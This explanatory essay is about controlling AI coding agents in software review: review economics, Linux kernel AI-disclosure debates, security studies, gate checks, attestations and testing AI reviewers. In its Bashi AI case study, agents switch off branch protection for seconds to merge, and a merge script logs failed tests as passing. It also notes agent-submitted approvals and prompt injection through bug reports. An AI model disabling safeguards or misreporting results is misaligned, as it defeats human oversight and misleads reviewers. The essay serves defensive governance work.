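Suppose reviewing the spelling correction takes Marta five minutes, which costs £4, and a harmful change of this kind would cost £200 on average. If she would catch half the harmful changes that pass the automated checks, her approval is worthwhile only if more than 4% of the changes that pass are harmful (0.04 × 0.5 × £200 = £4). That seems very unlikely if a simple program first confirms that the change affects only words, not links or numbers.

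The firm could settle this by approving 100 such corrections automatically and having someone check them all afterwards. If none were harmful, the true rate of harmful corrections would probably be below 3%, since the 95% upper confidence limit after `n` harmless cases is roughly 3/`n`. Automatic approval would then be the better choice. If several were harmful, the firm should go back to human approval or write a narrower rule.

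The pull request for a package update may show only a new version number, while the changed code is inside the package. Marta can approve that one line without learning anything about the new code. Monperrus lists such updates among the changes that agents already review with little human oversight.

Suppose one update in 1,000 is harmful despite passing the automated checks, and Marta needs 20 minutes, costing £16, to review the package properly. If the package only draws seating plans and a bad update would cost £10,000, the expected loss is £10 per update, so her review would cost more than it saved even if she caught every harmful update. If the package runs in the payment service and a bad update would cost £100,000, the expected loss is £100, and the review is worthwhile if she catches more than 16% of the harmful updates that get past the checks.

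To find out, Hanne could give Marta a mix of genuine updates and updates with planted flaws that had passed all the automated checks. If Marta caught well over 16% of the flawed ones, a person should approve packages for the payment service. If she caught fewer, the firm would do better to spend the money on automated checks of the packages themselves.

Joel wants to let returning customers spend up to £100, instead of £30, without an extra identity check by their bank. Under all three positions, a person reviews this change, so the practical question is how. A quick approval without a comment would satisfy a rule that a person must approve everything, but it would add very little protection. Hanne should review the change for security and try amounts just above and below the new limit.

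If 1% of such changes are harmful after passing the checks and each harmful change would cost £100,000, the expected loss is £1,000 per change. An hour of Hanne's time costs £48, so her review is worthwhile if she stops at least about 5% of the harmful changes. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so approving by habit would barely be worth the money, but a careful review probably would be.

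An experiment could show that people add too little to justify even this review. If careful reviewers caught none of 100 planted payment flaws that had passed every automated check, their true detection rate would probably be below 3%. The firm could then stop using human review to find flaws in this code. But someone would still have to decide whether to accept more fraud in exchange for faster checkout. No test can show that £100 is the correct limit, because that depends on how much risk the owners will accept.

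## Holding AI-written and human-written code to one security bar

Hanne's rules for spelling corrections, packages and payment limits depend on how much damage a change could do, not on who wrote it. But some companies and open-source projects refuse AI-written code or check it more strictly than human-written code. Whether they are right depends partly on what it would mean to hold both kinds of code to the same security bar, the security conditions that code must meet before release.

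### Three meanings of "the same bar"

"One security bar" can mean that AI-written and human-written code go through the same checks, that flaws in both get past those checks at the same rate, or that the same total number of flaws from each reaches customers. A company can achieve one of these without the others.

Suppose a company merges 500 human-written changes and 2,000 AI-written changes a week, and 2 flaws get through for every 1,000 changes of either kind. Each week, 1 flaw gets through in the human-written code and 4 in the AI-written code, because there are four times as many AI-written changes.

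Identical checks don't guarantee identical rates either. Let `N` be the number of changes, `f` the share that are flawed before checking and `c` the share of flawed changes that the checks catch. The number of flawed changes that escape is:

`N × f × (1 − c)`

Suppose 20 in every 1,000 human-written changes are flawed and the checks catch 90% of those, so 2 escape. If the AI-written changes are worse, with 30 flawed in every 1,000, the checks on them would have to perform like this:

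| What is equal | Flawed AI changes the checks must catch | Escapes per 1,000 AI changes | Escapes per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checks, with the same 90% success | 90% | 3 | 6 |
| The rate of escaping flaws | 93.3% | 2 | 4 |
| The total number of escaping flaws | 98.3% | 0.5 | 1 |

The third meaning is hard to turn into a rule for a single change, because every change may be acceptable while the total is still too high. When the total is too high, the company has to merge less or improve its checks. It should improve them wherever that is cheapest, since catching a flaw in human-written code lowers the total as much as catching one in AI-written code.

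The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, shows how fast code volume can grow. Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* counts the commits added while the kernel is open to new work for each version. They rose 58%, from 12,468 for version 7.0 to 19,671 for version 7.4, and Phoronix attributes much of the recent growth to AI. If the escape rate stayed the same, new flaws would have risen by 58% too. But many of the extra commits fix old bugs, so the kernel could still have become safer overall.

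### How the Linux kernel dropped its AI label

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line to a patch (a proposed code change). Adding that line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement about the right to contribute the code, which only a person can legally do. That person must also review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

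From early 2026, the kernel project also asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming any AI tool they had used. In July, Brauner (2026) shortened this to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model) in the patch *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, because naming models gave their makers free advertising. Brauner wanted to keep the tag for reviewers who pay special attention to AI-assisted work.

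Jeff Layton, another kernel developer, proposed removing the tag, arguing that not everyone used it and that nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, replied that he wanted to get people to follow the rule, since knowing that someone had used an LLM would affect how he reviewed the patch (quoted in Layton, 2026).

By October he had changed his mind, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*. Maintainers agreed at a meeting in Prague to drop the tag, and the guidance no longer mentions it. Linuxstans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes (about 10%) in the 7.3 cycle carried the tag. One maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors now use LLMs. Some people didn't know about the tag, and others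 left it out partly because they feared a backlash.

Laurent Pinchart objected to removing the tag without a replacement. In July, Pinchart (2026) had pointed out that a separate kernel document still asked contributors to disclose their use of code-generation tools. In October, he argued that a policy is useful even if some people cheat, because it tells them what the project expects. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that by this logic the kernel should also ban compilers, and wrote, "I expect people to understand what they are doing."

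A tag on 10% of changes doesn't help reviewers decide which patches need closer review, because they can't assume the other 90% are human-written. Pinchart is right, though, that an unenforceable rule can still influence honest people.

The Linux kernel's policy still doesn't treat AI-written and human-written code exactly alike. Its *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* lets a maintainer treat a tool-generated patch like any other, ask for more testing or reject it. It also tells contributors who generate patches automatically to expect extra scrutiny in proportion to how much the tool produced. Under the kernel's separate rules for AI assistants, an AI that looks for bugs must try to reproduce any that aren't trivial, write and test a fix, and leave a person to send the report.

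Kernel developers have also added a check that doesn't depend on AI-written code being labelled. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that they now run several leading models on each patch, partly to filter out nonexistent problems reported by a single model.

### Stricter checks and bans

According to Koch, SonarQube, a code analysis product sold by Sonar, can mark projects that contain AI-written code and apply stricter gates to them. The gates cover security, reliability, duplicated code, how much of the code the tests run, and whether someone has reviewed security-sensitive passages. Koch doesn't report how many extra flaws these gates catch.

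Labelling a whole project is easier than labelling every change. But if agents contribute to every project at a company, the stricter gates become its standard for all code.

OWASP says builds should fail if an outside package has a known vulnerability, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. For AI-written changes, it also asks for a named human owner, a record of the tool and model version, and closer review of build files and altered tests. One of its reasons is that AI tools sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and attackers watch for these invented names and publish malicious packages under them.

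A company could instead require a senior developer to sign off any AI-assisted change by a junior colleague. This would help if the junior developer didn't understand the code, but it would also give them a reason not to mention the AI. Amazon avoided this problem after the disputed Kiro outage by making peer review mandatory for access to production, a rule that doesn't depend on developers admitting how they wrote the code. GitLab says in its marketing that AI-generated security fixes go through the same approvals as any other change, so its approach doesn't depend on disclosure either.

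Other projects refuse AI-written code. *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the NetBSD operating system has banned it since 2024 and that System76 bans AI content in its COSMIC desktop software. According to Hackaday, the usual reasons for bans and tight restrictions are low-quality submissions, copyright and licensing.

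The copyright and licensing objections don't depend on how many vulnerabilities AI-written code contains. A project unsure whether it may legally distribute the code would have a reason to refuse it even if it were proven perfectly secure. The security argument for a ban is mainly about volume. A few volunteers can check only so many patches, and a ban reduces `N` in the formula if contributors obey it.

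A ban on AI-written code also doesn't have to cover AI tools that look for flaws. According to Linuxstans, Torvalds used LLM tools to investigate a reported bug in kernel code he found too obscure to follow. A test program confirmed the bug and found three more, all dating from 2013. NetBSD could look for bugs the same way and have people write the fixes.

### What the newest studies compare

Some studies give AI models programming tasks and test the resulting code. This measures `f`, the share of code that is flawed before anyone has checked it. Other studies examine code in real repositories, where people may already have rejected or fixed some of the worst of it.

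*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test of the first type, in which Wessling found that 45% of code samples written by AI models failed security tests. Newer and larger models did no better. Wessling works for Veracode, which sells security testing, and the test dates from 2025, before the current models. It also had no human baseline, so it can't show whether developers would have done better on the same tasks.

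*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that benchmark studies of security typically examine generated code without matched human code, and that direct comparisons have been narrower. One that it cites compared solutions from OpenAI's GPT models with human solutions on HumanEval, a collection of short programming exercises. Results on short exercises may not apply to a payment service, where a flaw can depend on how several files work together.

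*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) analysed 7,703 files from public repositories that were explicitly attributed to AI tools. About 12% of the files contained at least one identifiable flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw. ChatGPT accounted for 91.5% of the files, so the study provides little evidence about coding agents. The 12% may also be too low for program code, because people had used AI to write documentation in 39% of the files collected. If none of those files could contain a flaw, the rate among the rest would be about 20%. The study gives no comparable rate for human-written files.

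*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) covers only coding agents' "silent" pull requests, which attracted no discussion. It found that 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities, though a pull request that fixed one flaw and introduced another would count as no change. The other 1.47% include both pull requests that added vulnerabilities and ones that removed them. A pull request's effect on security made no difference to whether the project accepted it, which suggests that people weren't selecting these changes for security.

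Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, identified 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 by AI agents. A few weaknesses recurred, including injection flaws, where a program treats a user's input as a command, and path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Projects still merged many of the flawed pull requests and often rejected others for reasons such as inactivity or missing tests. The researchers used earlier studies to compare what influences acceptance for agents and for people, so their results don't show which group's code has more flaws.

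*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) is the closest match to Hanne's question. It compares code that AI probably wrote and real projects adopted with matched human-written code. The two were similar in structure, although the AI code had more comments and other files reused it less. The security differences depended on the programming language. This is evidence against using a single ratio to decide how much stricter every company should be with AI-written code.

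Even a perfect comparison of adopted code would not show how much effort went into checking. Suppose 40 in every 1,000 AI-written changes were flawed and reviewers caught 95% of them. Two flawed changes would get through, the same number as in the earlier example of human-written changes, where 20 were flawed and reviewers caught 90%. A company that saw only the equal results might relax its checks on AI-written code and let many more flaws through.

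### Why it is hard to tell who wrote a change

People and AI tools write many changes together. The kernel's guidelines for tool-generated content include the examples of a file that a coding assistant generated and a person cleaned up by hand, and a person's patch in which a chatbot wrote a single function. In October, Torvalds published a series of patches for which Claude Code wrote the code, the test programs and the first draft of the description under his direction. Calling them "AI-written" describes how he produced the text, but not who chose the design or took responsibility for it.

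Even when an agent clearly did the work, the pull request may not be marked. At Bashi AI, 657 pull requests were associated with agents, but only 229 of them carried an explicit agent marker. A rule that applied extra checks only to marked changes would have missed the other 428, or 65%.

It would also have treated the staff unequally. According to Manji, 170 of the markers were on pull requests from the two engineers' accounts, and by his figures the other 59 were on the lead's. The extra checks would have covered 72% of the engineers' pull requests and 12% of the lead's, although agents had opened almost all of the lead's unmarked pull requests that Manji could check. He found that the markers depended on the workflow rather than on who wrote the code.

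Missing markers also make AI-written and human-written code look more alike than they are. Let `a` be the share of AI-written changes that are flawed, `h` the share of human-written ones, and `u` the share of unmarked changes that AI actually wrote. If all the marked changes are AI-written and no worse or better than the unmarked AI ones, the difference between the marked and unmarked groups will be:

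`(1 − u) × (a − h)`

Excluding automatic package updates, 494 of Bashi AI's pull requests had no marker, and 428 of those were associated with agents, so `u` is about 0.87. If AI-written changes there had 10 more flaws per 1,000 than human-written ones, comparing marked with unmarked changes would show a difference of only about 1.3 per 1,000. The company might then wrongly conclude that AI-written and human-written code were equally safe.

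Software that guesses from the style of code whether AI wrote it can fill some of the gaps, but it will make mistakes. Suppose a project that bans AI-written code receives 1,000 patches, of which AI wrote 50. A detector that recognises 90% of AI-written patches and wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones would catch 45 of the 50, but it would also flag 95 patches that people had written. Contributors could also make detection harder, for example by deleting the extra comments typical of AI code.

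If an agent has its own account, the platform can mark every commit it pushes, so nobody has to remember to label them. This doesn't help when a developer copies a function from a chatbot and commits it under their own name.

If voluntary labels for AI-written code lead to slower review or rejection, people have a reason to leave them out. A company could instead treat every change as AI-written unless its author declares otherwise, so forgetting the declaration would lead to more checking, not less. At the Prague meeting, one maintainer half-jokingly suggested a "Not-assisted-by" tag, and another said he would find it useful for deciding whom to spend time helping. But if most developers use AI, nearly every change would get the strict checks, and the company might as well apply them to all its code.

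### Whether equal treatment is justified

The argument for holding AI-written and human-written code to the same security bar starts from the premise that a vulnerability harms users whether a person or an AI wrote it. This is true of any single flaw. If a stranger reads a customer's receipts through a flaw in a web page, the harm to the customer is the same whoever or whatever wrote the page.

Taken together, flaws in AI-written code could pose a different risk from those in human-written code if one model repeats the same mistake at hundreds of companies, because an attacker who learns to exploit it at one could try it at the others. The recurring weaknesses that Rabbi and colleagues found are consistent with this, but people also copy each other's mistakes, and the study doesn't measure whether models or people repeat mistakes more.

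Equal treatment also assumes that the same checks catch human-written and AI-written flaws equally well. This is usually true of two identical flaws, because an automated test gives the same result whoever wrote the code. But people and agents may make different mixes of mistakes. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of injection flaws and 30% of missing permission checks, such as the one on the receipts page. If human-written flaws are split evenly between the two types, the scanner catches 60% of them. If only a fifth of AI-written flaws are injection flaws and the rest are missing permission checks, it catches 42%.

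Those mixes are invented, and none of the recent studies measures how well the same checks perform on each kind of code. The premise is therefore unproven for a company's code as a whole. OWASP's examples of invented packages and deleted tests give good reason to think older checks may have gaps. The ticket firm can close these gaps without labels by blocking every package that isn't on an approved list and requiring a second person to review every deleted test. These rules would also protect it when Joel mistypes a package name or deletes an inconvenient test himself.

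The third premise, that reviewers understand both kinds of code equally well, has the least support. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites 2024 research by Ji and colleagues, which found that developers trust generated code too much, skip critical review and rate it as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary. That research predates most of today's coding agents.

More recently, in 2025, kernel developers debated Sasha Levin's use of an LLM to write a patch (Corbet, 2025). According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews, Levin hadn't disclosed that an LLM wrote the whole patch, including its description. The code worked but made the kernel slower, and neither review nor testing prevented this. Torvalds admitted that the patch hadn't been properly reviewed, partly because it had no AI label.

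This case is the best argument for labels in the kernel's own history, because a label might have led someone to read the patch more carefully. But it is only one patch, and human-written patches also slow the kernel down. The case also shows the danger of reviewing code less carefully when it has no label. The reviewers seem to have assumed that Levin had written and understood the code, and a label system that most people ignore would encourage the same assumption.

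Whether a person or an AI wrote a patch is a poor guide to how well the submitter understands it. An expert who directs an agent closely may understand the result better than a beginner understands code they typed themselves. Torvalds says the real problem is the growing number of patches from people who know neither the kernel nor how to use the AI tools. Linuxstans reports that nearly 800 people contributed for the first time in the 7.3 cycle.

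Asking directly about understanding is more reliable. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) reports that Mesa, an open-source graphics project, requires contributors to understand any generated code they submit. LWN, a Linux news site, described a draft resolution that would have combined this duty with an "[AI-Generated]" label. At the ticket firm, Marta could ask Joel to explain, without consulting the agent, how the receipts page checks who owns a receipt. If he can't, she should send the change back, whether the agent wrote it or he copied it from an old project.

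Hanne should therefore set one minimum bar for all code and add checks when a change touches payments, introduces a package, alters tests or has an author who can't explain it. She should still keep the automatic markers from the agent's account, because they would help her find out if the agent's work is worse. If twice as many flaws got past the same checks in the agent's changes to the payment service as in Marta's and Joel's, she would have good reason to check the agent's changes there more strictly until the difference disappeared.

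## Checking over time that the controls still work

A control can stop working without anyone noticing. An administrator may switch off an approval rule for an urgent fix and forget to switch it back on, or a model upgrade may make an AI reviewer worse at spotting missing permission checks. Hanne therefore needs continuous assurance, which is repeated, independent evidence that a control operated and had its intended effect. She may already have other evidence, but each kind has gaps:

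| Evidence | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A configured rule | GitHub requires an approval today | Someone switched the rule off for an hour last Tuesday |
| A passing scan | One scan found nothing serious in one version | Nobody scanned the next version |
| An annual audit | An outsider examined some of last year's changes | A control that fails the day after the audit may stay broken for a year |

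A check is independent if it doesn't rely on the agent or program whose work is being checked. In Abdo and Brom's study, an agent ran, judged and recorded its own checks, so they weren't independent.

A control can also operate without having its intended effect. Marta's account may have approved the right version of the receipts page after every test passed, but if strangers can still read customers' receipts, the review missed a flaw. Hanne can use platform records to see whether reviews took place, but she has to test the reviewers to find out whether they catch flaws.

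### Bashi AI's gate check

Manji wrote a check of the first kind for Bashi AI, the startup whose agents worked through people's accounts. For each merged pull request, it follows these steps:

1. Find the pull request's last commit, which is the exact revision that went into the merge.
2. Look for an approval of that commit, given before the merge by an account other than the author's. Ignore dismissed approvals and any that the same reviewer later replaced.
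3. Among the runs of the required test on that commit that started before the merge, take the latest. It must have finished successfully before the merge.
4. Pass the merge only if it meets both conditions.

The check can find merges that the approval rule should have stopped, because it doesn't rely on GitHub to report whether the rule was on. It also retrieves every run of the test. By default, GitHub's API returns only the latest run, so one that passed after the merge could hide an earlier failure.

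These are the results, excluding automatic package updates:

| Period in 2026 | Merges | Exact revision approved | Exact revision tested | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 (98%) |

The team hadn't started working under the rule during the setup period, so the low figure for that period doesn't mean that staff broke it. Most of those merges had passed their tests, but 264 had no approval from a second account, and another 22 had an approval that was for an earlier revision.

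Many of the later failures happened because agents switched off the protection. On 29 September, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Someone who looked at the settings once a day would have had about a 1 in 8,640 chance of seeing this. From the next day, under a recorded emergency procedure, scripts lifted the rule for administrators before each merge and restored it straight afterwards. Of the 18 merges that failed the check during the transition, all but four were approved later.

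The check also found tests that the company had wrongly recorded as passing. On 1 October, after someone reran a failed job, the merge script read the pull request's overall status instead of the result of the required test. It merged four pull requests, and nothing else blocked them because the protection was off. The company's change log listed all four as passing, but three had failed the test and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge.

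The six failures in the enforced period were merges into unprotected branches. Agents had built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each built on the branch of the one before. On 14 October, an agent merged seven of them into one another in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the pull request below it, so that pull request's approval no longer matched its code. Tests on the new versions began 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all passed.

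Those six merges didn't break Bashi AI's rule, which covered only the main and production branches. The combined change got a new approval and a new test before it entered main. This is why Manji recommends reporting results for each branch. The overall figure of 98% combines 263 out of 263 for main with 4 out of 10 for other branches.

The check can't detect an approval that no person considered. It reads the name of the approving account, so it passes all 71 merges that relied only on an approval submitted by an agent. It also requires a successful run of a test with a particular name, whatever that test contains, so a merge could still pass if an agent deleted half the test's contents. Hanne should keep a history of what the required test includes.

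Checking all 786 merged pull requests took about a thousand requests to GitHub, so a company could run the check every day. Manji ran it once, for the study, and says the evidence would be stronger if one of the engineers reran it. At the ticket firm, Hanne sets the rules, so Joel should run the check, using a read-only account.

### Signed statements about a change

Manji had to work out afterwards when protection had been on, because GitHub's audit log API wasn't available on the company's plan. He relied partly on the change log, which agents had helped to write and which contained the four false passes. A company can avoid some of this uncertainty by recording evidence at each merge in a signed statement called an attestation.

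Many attestations use in-toto, a framework for making verifiable claims about the steps that produce software. An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies the exact thing the claim is about, and a predicate, which contains the claim. A simplified statement about the payment service might look like this:

```
{
  "subject": [{ "digest": { "gitCommit": "9f2c41..." } }],
  "predicateType": "verification summary",
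  "predicate": {
    "verifier": { "id": "source-checker" },
    "timeVerified": "2026-11-02T14:35:00Z",
    "resourceUri": "payment-service",
    "verificationResult": "PASSED",
    "verifiedLevels": ["SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_3"]
  }
}
```

The last field refers to SLSA, a security standard for how organisations produce software. In November 2025, SLSA (2025) added a Source Track, which covers how people write, review and manage source code. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels, each of which includes the requirements of the levels below it:

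| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system such as Git |
| 2 | Preserve the branch's history and record how each revision came about |
| 3 | Enforce the organisation's own rules continuously on protected branches |
| 4 | Have two trusted persons agree to every change on those branches |

Continuity means that a rule counts only from the first revision it protected. If anyone adds a revision while the rule is off, the count starts again. Bashi AI's lapse lasted only ten seconds, but it would have restarted the count because a merge went through in that time.

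SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Level 4 requires two different trusted persons, either the uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers, to agree to the final revision. If Joel writes a change himself, Marta's approval is enough. If the coding agent uploads it from its own account, two people have to review it because the agent isn't a trusted person.

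This gives firms an incentive to let agents use employees' logins. If the agent uses Joel's login, the record shows a human uploader, and one approval appears to satisfy Level 4. A firm that gives its agent a separate identity has more accurate records but needs a second reviewer. The ticket firm should accept the extra review for the payment service and aim for Level 3 elsewhere.

An organisation may also exempt a "trusted robot" from review, such as a bot that updates packages, provided that no one person can influence the robot's identity or its own code. A coding agent might qualify on a literal reading, because a prompt injection changes neither. But an injection in a stranger's bug report can change what the agent writes, so Hanne shouldn't exempt it.

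As with the statements JFrog proposed, a valid signature shows that someone with the issuer's key signed this exact text, but not that the text is true. If Bashi AI's merge script had signed its four false passes, the signatures would have been valid. Similarly, a signed statement that two accounts agreed to a change would not show that two people agreed to it.

Koch likewise warns against treating an attestation as proof that software is safe, that it meets its requirements or that someone with authority accepted it. Even a correct test result can belong to the wrong commit. The ticket firm's release service should therefore check before each release who signed the attestation, whether its commit ID matches the version about to go live and whether it covers the current rules.

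### Testing AI reviewers

Anthropic starts new AI reviewers in shadow mode, with people approving their comments, but Clinton doesn't say how long this lasts or what result is good enough.

Anthropic gives similar advice to customers of Claude Ship, a set of agents it launched in November 2026. One agent can approve pull requests under a policy that the customer keeps in a repository file. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), Anthropic recommends that most customers start this agent in observe-only mode before making its approval a condition of merging. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the company's warning that the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

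Suppose the ticket firm runs such a trial on 200 changes while Marta and Hanne review them as usual. They reject ten, and the AI would have approved four of those. It missed 40% of what they caught, but with only ten cases, the true share could be from about 12% to 74%. The trial also can't reveal flaws that Marta, Hanne and the AI all missed.

Planted flaws help with both problems, because the tester knows where they are and can add as many as needed. Clinton doesn't report how many of his team's planted changes Anthropic's reviewers catch. Hanne could hide three kinds of flaw in otherwise ordinary pull requests: missing permission checks, invented package names and code that sends data to an outside address. She should do this in a copy of the repository that can't release anything, so a flaw that gets past the reviewer can't reach customers.

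If the AI catches 45 of 50 planted flaws, its long-run catch rate for flaws like these is probably between 78% and 97%. Hanne should look at the five it missed. If all five are missing permission checks, the AI has a serious weakness that the 90% average doesn't show. She should repeat the test with new flaws after every model upgrade, since an upgrade came before the incident in which Anthropic's fault-finding agent asked another agent to push its fix.

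*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Kwon, 2026) compared two ways of instructing an AI reviewer and found that small tests can easily mislead. A quality engineer first read five files and listed eight problems. The AI fully identified two of them with a detailed review procedure, and identified none with a short prompt.

The difference nearly disappeared when Kwon repeated the test in separate sessions and had the results scored without the scorer knowing which instructions had produced them. The detailed procedure then scored 6 out of 24 and the short prompt 5 out of 24. In a later test with 184 runs, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. The ticket firm should therefore repeat its own tests before it changes a gate, and whoever scores the results shouldn't know which reviewer produced them.

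### How many approvals to check

Once an AI reviewer can approve real changes, people need to keep checking some of its decisions. Suppose a fraction `p` of its approvals are bad. If someone checks `n` random approvals, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad one is:

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

If 1% of approvals are bad, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because the chance that all 299 are good is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. With a sample of 100, the chance of including a bad one is about 63%.

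A bad approval in the sample helps only if the person checking it notices the problem. If that person recognises a fraction `d` of bad approvals, the chance of detecting at least one is:

`1 − (1 − p × d)^n`

If the checker recognises only half of the bad approvals, the sample has to grow to 598. At 15 minutes per approval, that takes about 150 hours, twice as long as for 299. Hanne can estimate `d` by mixing a few known bad approvals into the sample without telling the checker which they are. The checker should look at the code before reading the AI's logged reasoning, because a persuasive explanation could make a flaw easier to overlook.

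These sample sizes assume a very large number of approvals. If the firm had made only 300 automated approvals and three were bad, a checker who never missed a bad approval would need to examine 189 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A firm with so few approvals may find it simpler to check all the automated approvals for its more sensitive code.

Anthropic weights its samples by risk, so people check a larger share of the riskier approvals. Suppose the ticket firm automatically approved 900 spelling corrections and 100 package updates in a year, and has time to check 100 of them. A purely random sample would include about ten package updates. Hanne could instead choose 60 package updates and 40 spelling corrections at random.

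She then has to correct for this choice when she estimates the overall rate. If 3 of the 60 updates and 1 of the 40 corrections are bad, 4% of the sample is bad. But updates make up only a tenth of the year's approvals, so the estimated rate for the year is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 2.5% = 2.75%. A program that the coding agent can't influence should pick the sample.

### From one flaw to new instructions and tests

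When a check finds a flaw, the firm can use it to prevent similar ones. Clinton says that when an agent at Anthropic discovers a bug class (a type of mistake that can recur), the company updates its CLAUDE.md files, which contain instructions that Claude reads before it writes code. He warns that the whole system degrades if a discovered bug class is never added to those files.

Anthropic's Claude Code team applies the same idea to review comments. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* reports that when the AI reviewer keeps raising the same problem, the team updates the instructions or adds an automatic rule that flags the mistake. After an incident, the team also asks which layer of checking should have caught the fault.

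At the ticket firm, the receipts page belongs to a class of pages that look up a record by its number without checking who owns it. After fixing the page, the firm should take four further steps:

1. Scan the existing code for the same mistake. The pages for downloading tickets and viewing refunds may have copied it.
2. Extend the stranger's-receipt test to every page that shows customer data.
3. Tell the coding agent, in its instruction file, to check the owner before returning any customer record.
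4. Plant a new version of the flaw a few weeks later, to see whether the reviewers now catch it.

Instructing the agent is the easiest of these steps but also the least reliable. Abdo and Brom cite a benchmark that gave agents explicit constraints. The best system met about 70% of the individual constraints, but met all of them on only 19% of tasks. A required test still blocks the merge when the agent doesn't follow its instructions, as long as the agent can't change the test without anyone noticing.

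Outdated instructions can also cause mistakes. In another experiment that Abdo and Brom cite, when nobody had corrected an outdated instruction file, agents followed it instead of the existing code in about 90% of their choices. If the file tells the agent to use `check_owner` and Joel later replaces that function with a safer one, the agent may keep using the old function for months.

Someone has to review the instruction file regularly. Hanne should also add it to the list of files that need her or Marta's approval, because anyone who can edit it can influence all the code the agent writes afterwards.

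### Measures for the ticket firm

Clinton says Anthropic closely monitors a dashboard of measures from every security process. The ticket firm could start with five, although each can improve while security gets worse:

| Measure | Why it is useful | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that reached customers, by risk tier | Shows which code needs better checks | It falls if the firm stops looking, or moves risky code to a lower tier |
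| Time from discovery to repair | Shows how quickly the firm responds | It leaves out flaws that are still open and the time before discovery |
| Share of planted flaws caught | Tests whether reviewers are effective | It rises if the firm keeps reusing flaws that the reviewers have seen |
| Share of merges that pass the gate check, by branch | Shows whether the approval rule operated | It can be 100% when agents submit the approvals |
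| Share of changes reverted | Gives an early warning of faults that people notice | It misses quiet flaws and can fall while the number of reverts rises |

Suppose the firm finds two escaped flaws in the payment service in one quarter and eight in the next. The service may be no less safe than before, because six of the eight may be old flaws that a rescan uncovered. Hanne should record when each flaw entered the code as well as when somebody found it. Even then, the newest code will tend to look safest, because people have had less time to find its flaws.

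Repair times can also mislead. If the firm repairs three flaws in one, two and three days but has left four others open for 100 days, the median is two days for the repaired flaws but at least 100 days for all seven. If the receipts page exposed customers' data for six months before anyone noticed, customers were at risk for those six months even if the firm repaired the page within a day of discovery.

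Anthropic's figures for its Claude Code team illustrate why a lower revert rate may not mean fewer reverts. From June to September 2026, merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) points out that nobody has independently checked Anthropic's figures.

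According to @IT, that team wants most pull requests to need the attention of at most one person, who can be the author. It tracks how long each pull request waits for a person and how many human approvals and comments it gets, along with the revert and incident rates. If those rates rise, the team concludes that it has only moved the work elsewhere, not saved people's time. Tracking the rates is a sensible safeguard against judging reviews by speed alone, although neither reflects vulnerabilities that nobody has noticed.

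Hanne should decide in advance what she will do when a measure gets worse. For example, she could go back to requiring human approval for package updates if the AI reviewer catches fewer than 80% of the flaws planted in them. Otherwise, when the figure drops to 75% in a busy week, the firm may be tempted to accept it.
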